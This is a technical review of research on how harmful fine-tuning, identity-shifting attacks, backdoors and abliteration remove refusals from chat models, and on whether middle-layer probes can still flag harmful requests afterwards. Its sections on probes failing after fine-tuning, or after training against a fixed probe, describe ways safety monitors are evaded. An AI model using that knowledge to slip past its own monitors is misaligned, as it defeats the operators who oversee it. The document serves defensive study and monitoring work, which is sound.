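# What fine-tuning attacks, backdoors and abliteration change inside a language model's safety mechanisms

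## How chat models refuse, and how to look inside one that no longer does

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most chat models are also trained to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide a chat model's training into three stages. Pre-training on a large body of text gives the model its capabilities. Instruction fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, teaches it to apply those capabilities to users' requests. Safety fine-tuning then teaches it to favour outputs that people judge safe. After this last stage, the model can usually still produce the harmful answer, but it has learned to refuse instead.

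Anyone who can change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can remove its refusals. Harmful fine-tuning does this by training the model further on examples that teach it to comply. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a small, curated dataset can make a model unsafe while leaving it useful for ordinary work, and even data without openly harmful content can weaken its safety. The damage may also go unnoticed, because the harmful examples may be only a small fraction of the training data and the usual tests of task performance may not detect it (*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, 2026).

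A backdoor is behaviour that training has tied to a trigger in the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that behaves normally when the year in its context is 2023 and dangerously when it is 2024. Tests that never include the trigger will not reveal the dangerous behaviour.

Abliteration edits a model's weights, without any training, so that the model can no longer produce internal activity along its refusal direction. Removing this direction from the model's activity stops it refusing, and adding the direction makes it refuse harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the edit in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, after finding such a direction in 13 open chat models.

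A model altered in any of these ways answers requests that it used to refuse, but the answers alone do not show what has changed inside. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as sharply as before and comply anyway. In the second case, a monitor running alongside the model could use that distinction to flag harmful use even when the model no longer refuses.

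### The chain from a harmful request to a refusal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. An activation here means the vector at one layer and one token. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, an early layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

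Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, divide refusal into three stages: the model recognises a harmful instruction, produces the opening words of a refusal, and completes the refusal without slipping into a harmful answer. The first stage includes both detecting features of harmfulness and translating them into a signal to refuse, and more recent work gives reason to treat these as separate steps. *HARC* (2026) compares the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and finds them most alike around layer 12 and least alike in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the decision to refuse draws on harmfulness, one narrow component of the moral content that a model represents, whereas an explicit moral judgment draws on much more of that content. Refusal can therefore be divided into four steps: recognising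 harm, turning that recognition into a decision to refuse, beginning the refusal, and completing it.

The opening words of an answer influence much of what follows, because a model writes one token at a time and continues from what it has already written. Earlier work reviewed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer.

Safety training shapes a model's behaviour but leaves open how the model produces it. The common methods train the model to imitate example refusals, to favour the better of two answers, or to make bad answers less likely and good ones more likely. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) observes that all of these methods train on the model's outputs and never inspect how the model represents them internally.

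Small changes to the weights are enough to produce the behaviour that safety training adds, as Jain and colleagues found in 2024 on models that are now dated. They built a toy language in which every request combines a task with an object, because a task like "design" is safe with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They trained small models on this language and subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after. The difference acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones, and it shifted the unsafe ones mostly in directions that the original weights did not produce. This separated safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, which moved further apart when Jain and colleagues added a larger multiple of the difference to the original weights. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also showed the two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers.

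Later measurements show that a small change in weights can still turn the directions that a detector relies on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared four base models (models fresh from pre-training) with the chat versions their developers made from them, and found that instruction tuning had turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 34 degrees. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives a clue to where in the text such changes occur. For one property, the authorship of a text, post-training left the representation at the text's own tokens nearly unchanged but reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. If safety training works similarly, an attacker has a narrow target and does not need to alter the model's recognition of unsafe prompts.

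### Three accounts of what an attack does

The simplest explanation of lost refusal is erasure, in which the attack destroys the model's internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, leaving it no basis for refusing. In disconnection, the difference survives but no longer leads to a refusal. In displacement, the difference moves to another place or direction inside the model, where a detector built for the original model does not find it.

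Under erasure, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, should find nothing even when retrained on the altered model. The model should also misjudge requests when asked whether they are harmful, and restoring the refusal signal should not make it refuse the right requests again. Under disconnection, a probe trained on the original model should still work, the model should still call the request harmful when asked, and repairing the broken link should restore refusal. Under displacement, the old probe should fail but a new one should succeed. Displacement can also cause disconnection if the signal has moved to where neither the old probe nor the model's own later layers can read it. Different accounts may fit different attacks, or different layers of the same model.

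*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) shows that models that behave alike can differ internally. Kabir and Tiganj made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests in three ways: training on harmful answers, training with a reward for harmful answers, and abliteration. All three brought the models close to the top of a five-point harmfulness scale. When asked to judge the requests instead of fulfilling them, the reward-trained models judged much as the originals did, which fits disconnection. The models trained on harmful answers lost this ability in both families. Abliteration damaged it in Qwen but left it nearly intact in Llama. Restoring the original refusal direction repaired the abliterated models well and the reward-trained ones partly, but it did not repair those trained on harmful answers.

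The evidence does not establish that training on harmful answers erases a model's ability to recognize harm, because the same training broadly damaged its other abilities. The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.9 to 2.4, and its score for following instructions fell from 60.3 to 23.6. A model in that state may fail to judge harm because it fails at most tasks given in words. Kabir and Tiganj also acknowledge that they could not fully match the training settings of the different routes. Since a model's verdict on a request depends on both recognition and general competence, there is good reason to look at activations directly.

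### Directions, probes and interventions

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract two averages. A researcher records the activation at a fixed layer and token for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and computes

r = (mean activation over harmful prompts) − (mean activation over harmless prompts)

The vector r runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one. This difference in means is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because an intact chat model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so r reflects both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed many such vectors, at different layers and tokens, and chose among them by their effect on the model's behaviour. Without a check like this, nobody can tell which of the two properties r represents.

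A linear probe turns a direction into a detector. It gives each activation x a score,

score = w · x + b

where w is a vector of weights and b an offset, and it calls the prompt harmful if the score exceeds a threshold, usually zero. The difference in means can serve as w, or a standard fitting procedure can learn w from labelled examples. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The measure depends only on the order of the scores. It therefore ignores where the threshold lies, although a monitor that has to raise an alarm cannot do without one.

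For altered models, it matters greatly whether a probe was trained before or after the alteration. Researchers take a frozen probe from one version of a model and apply it unchanged to a later version. Leong and colleagues, for instance, computed theirs on the original Llama 2 chat model and ran it on the attacked copies. A refit probe is trained on the altered model's activations. Its accuracy can mislead, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a classifier can find some boundary between almost any two small groups of examples. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing it with a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels, and only the margin over that control counts as evidence.

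Probes observe. To find out what a signal does, researchers intervene on it. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs, and shows how behaviour changes. Removal deletes the part of each activation that lies along a direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. If the model then behaves differently, it was using something along that direction. If nothing changes, the result is less informative, because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another path.

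Activation patching tests one layer and token position at a time. Leong and colleagues explain it with two prompts that differ in a single word, one asking how to make a bomb and the other how to make a pie. They run both prompts, copy one activation from the bomb run into the pie run, and let the model compute the rest. Then they measure how far the next-token scores have moved from "Sure" towards "Sorry", on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is full refusal. A high value means the information behind the refusal had already reached that layer and token.

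### Readable and used are different things

A probe with a high AUC shows that a classifier can tell harmful from harmless using the model's activations, but not that the model itself uses that information. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes this distinction and points to causal methods for finding out which properties a model uses. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the distinction. For *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained a model on data in which one property was random noise, unrelated to the task, and probes still detected that property well above chance.

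*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives the clearest recent example of the difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses. It studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read three properties from the activations: the depth of nesting, a distance within the structure, and which open bracket must be closed next. Removing depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but cutting the attention link that supplies the open bracket made performance collapse. The contrast is smaller but still large in a language model of ordinary size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true-or-false probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B into component features. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered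 only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

Disconnection is the claim that an attack leaves a signal readable but stops the model from using it. Probes can show that the signal is still readable, but showing that refusal depended on it before the attack requires an intervention on the original model. A monitor requires less evidence because it only has to detect, and Barez and colleagues defend probes for that purpose, since a detector can work without any account of the mechanism. A method that tries to restore refusal from the surviving signal has to make the model use the signal again, and a high probe AUC doesn't guarantee that the model will.

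A probe for harm may also be detecting alarming words rather than harm itself. Harmful requests tend to contain such words, and an altered model still has to represent them to answer the request, so a probe could keep a high AUC after an attack from vocabulary alone. Tsatsos tested for this with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the same alarming words occur in innocent and harmful questions ("kill a Python process", "kill a person"). A classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.728, and probes on the four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931, so on these prompts the probes detected more than vocabulary. The margin was narrower on prompts from another benchmark, where the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The same probes also flagged 29% to 42% of requests that merely sounded dangerous, so some of the harm recognition measured this way is a response to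 alarming wording.

### A worked example: shift, rotation, merger

A two-dimensional example can show why frozen and refit probes can disagree. Suppose four harmless prompts have activations at (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and four harmful prompts have activations at (1, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The centres are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so the difference in means is r = (4, 0). The probe's score is then the first coordinate, with a threshold of 0. The harmless prompts score between −3 and −1 and the harmful ones between 1 and 3, so the AUC is 1.0 and the threshold separates the two groups without error.

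Suppose fine-tuning changes the model in one of three ways. A shift moves every point four units to the left. A rotation turns every point a quarter turn about the origin, which puts the harmless centre at (0, −2) and the harmful centre at (0, 2). A merger moves the harmful cluster on top of the harmless one.

| Change | Frozen probe's AUC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Refit probe's AUC |
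|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Merger | 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |

After the shift, the harmful prompts score between −3 and −1 and the harmless ones between −7 and −5. The frozen probe still ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, so its AUC stays perfect, but it flags nothing because every score is below the threshold of zero. Moving the threshold to −4 fixes this without changing the direction. After the rotation, the first coordinate takes the values −1, 0, 0 and 1 in both clusters, so no threshold on it can separate them. A refit probe uses the second coordinate instead and separates the clusters completely. After the merger, the two averages coincide, so r is zero and refitting gives no direction to use.

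A monitor flags nothing after either the shift or the merger, even though the distinction survives the shift intact and is lost in the merger. Similarly, the frozen probe's AUC can't be used to tell rotation from merger. A frozen probe's failure is therefore poor evidence of erasure until someone has tried refitting the probe.

Shifts occur in real models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that training against a fixed probe moved harmful and harmless activations together across the probe's boundary, while the model kept giving harmful answers. A new probe still separated the two as well as before. A threshold can fail even if the model is unchanged. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from the other benchmark.

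Rotations in real models are mostly smaller than a quarter turn, and small ones cost little. In the example above, a turn of 30 degrees leaves the lowest harmful score at 0.87 and the highest harmless score at −0.87, so neither the AUC nor the threshold suffers. For larger, overlapping clouds Tsatsos gives a formula. Let d′ be the distance between the centres of two equal, round, bell-shaped clouds, in units of their spread. Then

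AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a frozen probe whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of d′. One of the models in that study is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Its own probe reached 0.930, and its harm direction had turned by 35 degrees from the base model's. The formula predicts about 0.89 for the base model's frozen probe; Tsatsos measured 0.897. Across eight such successor models the frozen probe's AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

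None of those eight had been attacked. Harmful fine-tuning can turn the directions further. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that they turned by 54.4 degrees on average, and that the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. By the same arithmetic, a frozen probe would keep 58% of the separation, and one that should reach 0.93 would drop to about 0.80. These are only estimates, since Tsatsos found that the angle is a poor guide to how well a probe survives, because movement at right angles to w does not change the score.

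Refitting a probe after further training may recover only part of its lost accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through further training on a coding task. The score of a frozen probe for a property of the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refit at each step fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the information may be gone, or a linear probe may no longer be able to reach it, and the comparison doesn't show which. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports more successful repairs. Undoing the rotation alone recovered about half of the drift in its models, and a fuller linear map with a shift restored the old probe in all nine cases. Fitting that map requires no labels, but it does require activations from both versions of the model on the same inputs, so the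 operator must still have the original and suspect that the copy has changed.

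## Llama 2 after two kinds of fine-tuning attack

Two fine-tuning attacks can make a model equally compliant while changing it in different ways. In May 2024, Leong and colleagues published an early comparison of such attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer model from Meta that they chose for its unusually extensive safety training. The model is now several generations old and the study is mainly of historical interest, but researchers have since asked the same questions about newer models.

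Both attacks come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In the explicit harmful attack, the attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them. In the identity-shifting attack, the training examples give the model a new identity as an obedient assistant. These examples contain nothing explicitly harmful, so screening for harmful content does not reliably stop it.

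Leong and colleagues applied each attack to a separate copy of Llama 2. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full compliance. The original model averaged close to 1, while both altered copies averaged about 4.5, with roughly three quarters of their answers rated 5. Leong and colleagues chose versions of the two copies with nearly equal scores so that internal differences would reflect the kind of attack and not its severity. Both copies stayed about as harmful without the system prompts used in the attack training, so their compliance came from the altered weights.

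### Recognising the harmful request

Leong and colleagues first traced how information about harm travels through the original model. They wrote 55 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one that differed in as few words as possible, and applied activation patching to the pairs.

The information about harm starts at the harmful words. Around layer 10 it reaches the beginning of the marker that closes the user's turn, which is part of the fixed template around every request to a chat model. Around layer 14 it reaches the end of that marker and the final token of the prompt, where the model forms the first word of its answer. Later layers turn it into a signal to refuse.

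*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* points to the same part of the network, identifying a block of middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. According to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, this block runs from layer 6 to layer 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The template also plays a role in models other than Llama 2. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions in various aligned models rely too heavily on the template tokens.

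Leong and colleagues used frozen probes to test whether the attacks had interrupted this flow. They combined 110 harmful requests of their own with 110 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and set half aside for testing. They used the other half to compute the difference in means at the final token for each layer of the original model. They then ran these probes on both altered copies. A second test used 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from another public collection. They scored the probes by AUC and by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

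On the original model, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts accurately from about layer 14 through the last layer. They did almost exactly as well on the identity-shifted copy. On the copy trained on explicitly harmful data, they also worked well from layer 14, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond layer 19.

Leong and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the activations. Explicit harmful training moved the activations for harmful prompts much further than those for harmless prompts. Identity shifting moved both by about the same distance, roughly as far as explicit training moved those for harmless prompts. Leong and colleagues infer that identity shifting moves activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't prove this, because a common shift along that direction would also produce them. Such a shift would leave AUC unchanged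 but would usually lower F1, so the nearly unchanged probe results make a large shift of this kind unlikely.

The fall on the explicitly trained copy is harder to interpret. Leong and colleagues conclude that the attack disrupts the transmission of the harm signal in the upper layers. But the probes were frozen, so the fall may mean either that these layers no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones or that they now encoded the distinction along another direction. The measured distances fit both readings, because harmful prompts would move further than harmless ones whether they merged with the harmless cluster or moved away from it in a new direction. Refitting the probes on the same layers could have helped to decide between the two, and later studies have done this on newer models.

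It is also unclear whether the upper-layer probes detect harm or refusal, because a difference in means can reflect both. The patching results show that harm information has already become a signal to refuse in the upper layers, so probes from those layers are more likely to reflect refusal. Such probes could fail on a model that no longer refuses, even if it still recognised harm. But this explanation doesn't fit the identity-shifted copy, which had also stopped refusing, because the same probes worked on it up to the last layer.

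Training on harmful examples does not always produce such a fall. Lee and colleagues trained six newer chat models this way and tested frozen probes on them. In Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, they placed probes at layers 9, 14, 19 and 24, and the AUC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997. Layer 24 is well inside the range where the probes failed on Llama 2. Those scores come from the prompts used to fit the probes, but on new prompts the AUC was still 0.824 to 0.942. The two studies used different training examples, prompts and fitting methods, so it is unclear why their results differ.

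The case for disconnection is stronger for the identity-shifted copy, and a repair experiment supports it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's safety score, the share of harmful test requests that did not succeed, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so ten could hardly have rebuilt everything it had taught. Most of the model's ability to refuse had probably survived the attack without affecting its answers. The score counts only harmful requests, however, so a model that refused everything would also score 100%.

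### Choosing the first words

A model computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each possible token. Leong and colleagues collected the tokens that the original and altered models most often favoured for starting an answer to a harmful request. They compared each token's average logit before and after each attack. The table shows some of the tokens that both attacks affected, along with the averages over each attack's full list.

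| First token | Change after explicit harmful training | Change after identity shifting |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "As" | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| Average of suppressed tokens | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| "To" | +2.3 | +4.2 |
| Average of boosted tokens | +4.1 | +3.9 |

The suppressed tokens mostly begin refusals, and explicit harmful training lowered them nearly twice as much as identity shifting did. The two attacks raised the tokens that begin compliant answers by similar amounts. Explicit harmful training most raised "1", which begins a numbered list, while identity shifting strongly raised "Of", presumably as the start of "Of course".

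A factor of two in logits can make little difference to behaviour. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 2.7. Explicit training changed the difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Here" by 14.0 units, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2 million. Identity shifting changed it by 9.6 units, a factor of about 15,000. Either change can turn a confident refusal into a confident acceptance, which is consistent with the nearly equal harmfulness scores.

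To investigate which parts of the model produced the change, Leong and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes the output of a single attention module or MLP through the model's final read-out step. This estimates how much that component directly adds to each token's logit.

In both copies, the MLP in the last layer contributed most to the change. It strongly raised the compliant openings and changed the refusal words little or not at all. Attention modules above layer 23 also raised the compliant openings in both copies. Leong and colleagues conclude that these late additions overwhelm the refusal signal from earlier layers. Explicit harmful training also made the MLPs of roughly layers 18 to 23 lower the refusal words, while identity shifting had no significant effect of this kind.

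Layers 18 to 23 overlap with the region where the frozen probes began to fail on the explicitly trained copy. Leong and colleagues infer that the attack weakens the refusal signal through the MLPs in these layers. The overlap makes this plausible, but the logit lens measures only a component's direct contribution, not its effects through later layers. A stronger test would be to put the original MLPs back into the attacked copy and check whether refusals return.

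Some methods try to make a model safer by steering its activations in earlier layers. Leong and colleagues expect these methods to work less well on attacked models, because the upper layers may override the added signal. Kabir and Tiganj later found that restoring the refusal direction did not repair models trained on harmful answers, which fits this expectation.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. Using only the models' outputs, they compared its next-token probabilities with the original's at each position in the answer, and found that they diverged most at the first few tokens. Very little training raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

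### Completing a refusal

If an attack changed only the first words of a model's answer, supplying the start of a refusal should make the model refuse again. To test this, Leong and colleagues took refusals written by the original model, cut them off at different lengths, and had each altered copy continue them. They used Llama Guard 2, a separate model, to classify the results as safe or unsafe. To compare the copies, they divided the number of unsafe answers given after a refusal opening by the number given without one.

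Even when the refusal opening was lengthened to 50 tokens, the copies still gave about half as many unsafe answers as they did with no opening. The identity-shifted copy generally did worse than the explicitly trained one, although its harm signal had survived better. Adding Llama 2's default safety instructions to the prompt helped both copies only a little.

Starting the answer with a refusal phrase reduces harmful answers more in a model that has never had safety training than in the attacked copies. Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its answer with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. That is 3% to 24% of the rate without a phrase, compared with about half for the attacked copies. The two groups used different prompts and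 judges, so the reductions are only roughly comparable.

The gap is still large enough to suggest that fine-tuning attacks do more than remove safety training and expose the base model. Base models learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, and both attacks seem to have weakened that tendency too. Restoring the first words of a refusal is then not enough to restore safe behaviour, and a monitor that checked only the start of an answer could pass an unsafe one.

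### The proposal to monitor with middle-layer probes

The probes from layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate at recognizing harmful requests on both altered copies. Leong and colleagues therefore suggested that an operator could fit such probes on the original model and use them to detect harmful requests to its fine-tuned or attacked versions. The operator would then not need a separate safety classifier such as Llama Guard.

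The choice of layers is sensible because the harm information has reached the final token by layer 14, and the MLPs that explicit harmful training changed to work against refusal are in higher layers. Changes above a layer cannot affect that layer's activations on the same prompt, because information only moves upward through the network. But fine-tuning can also change the lower layers, and another attack might leave them less useful to a probe than these two did.

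A working monitor also needs a threshold, and thresholds have proved less reliable than rankings after fine-tuning. In the six newer models that Lee and colleagues tested, frozen probes kept an AUC of 0.750 to 0.995 after the models were trained on harmful examples, but their accuracy at the original threshold ranged from 0.500 (chance) to 0.950. Accuracy was at most 0.60 in 49 of 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, and tended to be lowest where the probe scores had moved furthest. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts recovered part of the lost accuracy, so a probe may need recalibration each time someone fine-tunes the model.

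Leong and colleagues' choice of prompts probably made detection look easier than it is, because their harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources and differed in subject and style. Lee and colleagues tested a similar pairing, with harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.992. Leong and colleagues had 55 closely matched pairs but used them for patching, not to test the probes.

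Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both kinds of prompt from a single dataset. The word-based classifier then reached 0.834 to 0.846, and the frozen probes beat it in 67 of the 72 combinations. This makes it more likely that probes on attacked models can detect something beyond vocabulary. They may not detect harm alone, though, since Tsatsos found that probes on unattacked models often flagged harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

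Lee and colleagues also fitted probes to three base models that had never had safety training. These probes reached an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for probes on the corresponding chat models. Most of the distinction therefore comes from pre-training, which may be why the signal survives attacks that undo safety training. This is encouraging for monitoring, but a successful probe is weak evidence that any of the refusal mechanism remains, because a probe would work nearly as well on a model that never learned to refuse.

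The Llama 2 tests used few prompts, which limits what can be concluded about a monitor in use. The first probe test had 55 harmful and 55 harmless prompts. For a set that size, a standard formula puts the sampling error on an AUC of 0.95 at about 0.04 either way. The sharp fall in the upper layers is probably too large to be noise, but a small loss on the identity-shifted copy could have gone unnoticed. False alarms are even harder to measure. The two test sets together contained 155 harmless prompts, and a probe that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have about 20,000 false alarms a day.

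Leong and colleagues acknowledge that studying only one model limits how far their results generalise, but defend the choice by saying its safeguards were strong enough to be worth studying. They also point out that the two attacks do not cover all possible attacks. Neither attack was designed to defeat a probe, so the results do not show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

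## Judging harm and deciding to refuse happen at different points in the prompt

Leong and colleagues' probes on Llama 2 read the final token of the prompt, where they may have picked up refusal as well as harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by also reading an earlier token. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, all released before 2025, and others have since found the same separation in somewhat newer models.

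### Two token positions

After the user's instruction, the chat template adds a few fixed tokens that cue the model to answer. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. If the request is "How do I make a cake?", the instruction ends at the question mark, and the prompt ends a few tokens later with the template's closing marker.

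Each token can draw on everything before it, so the model can use the entire request at both positions. Any difference between the two positions must come from what the model computes over the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues chose these positions because they had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing template tokens were missing. This suggested that a refusal sometimes forms only on those tokens, as Leong and colleagues' patching experiments had also suggested.

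### Requests that the model gets wrong

Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, but they come apart when the model makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected four groups of plainly worded requests: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted, and harmless ones that it refused. They used the two groups that the model handled correctly to define two clusters, and then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. One version of their score is

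s(x) = cos(x, H) − cos(x, B)

where x is the activation for a request, H represents the cluster of refused harmful requests and B the cluster of accepted harmless ones. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A high score means that the request resembles the refused harmful ones.

At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted tended to be closer to the refused harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused tended to be closer to the accepted harmless cluster. At the last token of the prompt the pattern reversed, and both kinds of mistake were closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction, but only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all the models.

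Models often wrongly refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. If vocabulary alone determined the clusters, the wrongly refused requests should have landed among the harmful ones at the last instruction token. They mostly did not, which is evidence that the activations reflect more than alarming words. This is only a tendency, however, and is consistent with the false alarms that Tsatsos found.

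Zhao and colleagues raise a second possible explanation for the reversal at the last prompt token. The activations there might still represent harmfulness, and the model might accept some harmful requests because it has misclassified them as harmless by that point. This would produce the same clusters, so clustering alone cannot rule it out, and they turned to interventions.

### A question with the answer words swapped

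Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters, and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. According to their slides, the cosine between the two directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it. This is expected if harm recognition feeds into refusal, but the harmfulness direction could either represent harm or just be another way to trigger a refusal. To tell which, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a harmful request calls for an agreeable word and a harmless request for a negative one.

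The researchers described what the user wanted and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Because "Certainly" often begins a compliant answer and "No" resembles a refusal, a direction that only pushes the model towards refusing should produce "No". A direction that makes a request seem harmful should instead produce "Certainly". The slides show the outcome for two requests.

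| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction passes this test well. Adding it makes the model call a cake recipe harmful, and subtracting it makes the model call a bomb harmless. The model calls the recipe harmful using a word that is the opposite of a refusal, so the direction cannot merely push the model towards refusing.

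The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. The cake example is weak support for this, because the model would have answered "No" anyway. The answer would also have been "No" if the direction had changed the judgment but pushed the model towards saying "No". The bomb example is more informative, because adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. It therefore seems to favour negative words whatever the request. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would show more clearly whether the direction also affects the judgment.

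When Zhao and colleagues posted a summary on LessWrong, a discussion forum, a reader asked whether the "refusal rate" in their chart for this test was just the share of "No" answers. If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal, because a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to. This might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal, though the reader accepted that the main contrast between the two directions still held.

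Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the chart showed the share of "No" answers. They replied that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal, with the context determining which words. They considered this shallower than a decision to decline, and left open whether models represent such a decision at all. When the reader asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", Zhao and colleagues said they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something like "No".

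The exchange limits what researchers can conclude when an altered model loses its refusal direction. An attack that removed only the tendency to produce refusal words could leave the model's assessment of the request unchanged.

### After harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training models to accept harmful instructions. They found that the training reversed the models' refusals but had "minimal impact" on their internal belief of harmfulness. "Belief" here means the cluster that a request's activation falls into. One sentence in the LessWrong summary says the fine-tuned models view harmful instructions as harmless, but this must be a slip, because the sentence before it calls the harm signal robust to such attacks. Zhao and colleagues also write on their project page that the signal "remained largely unchanged".

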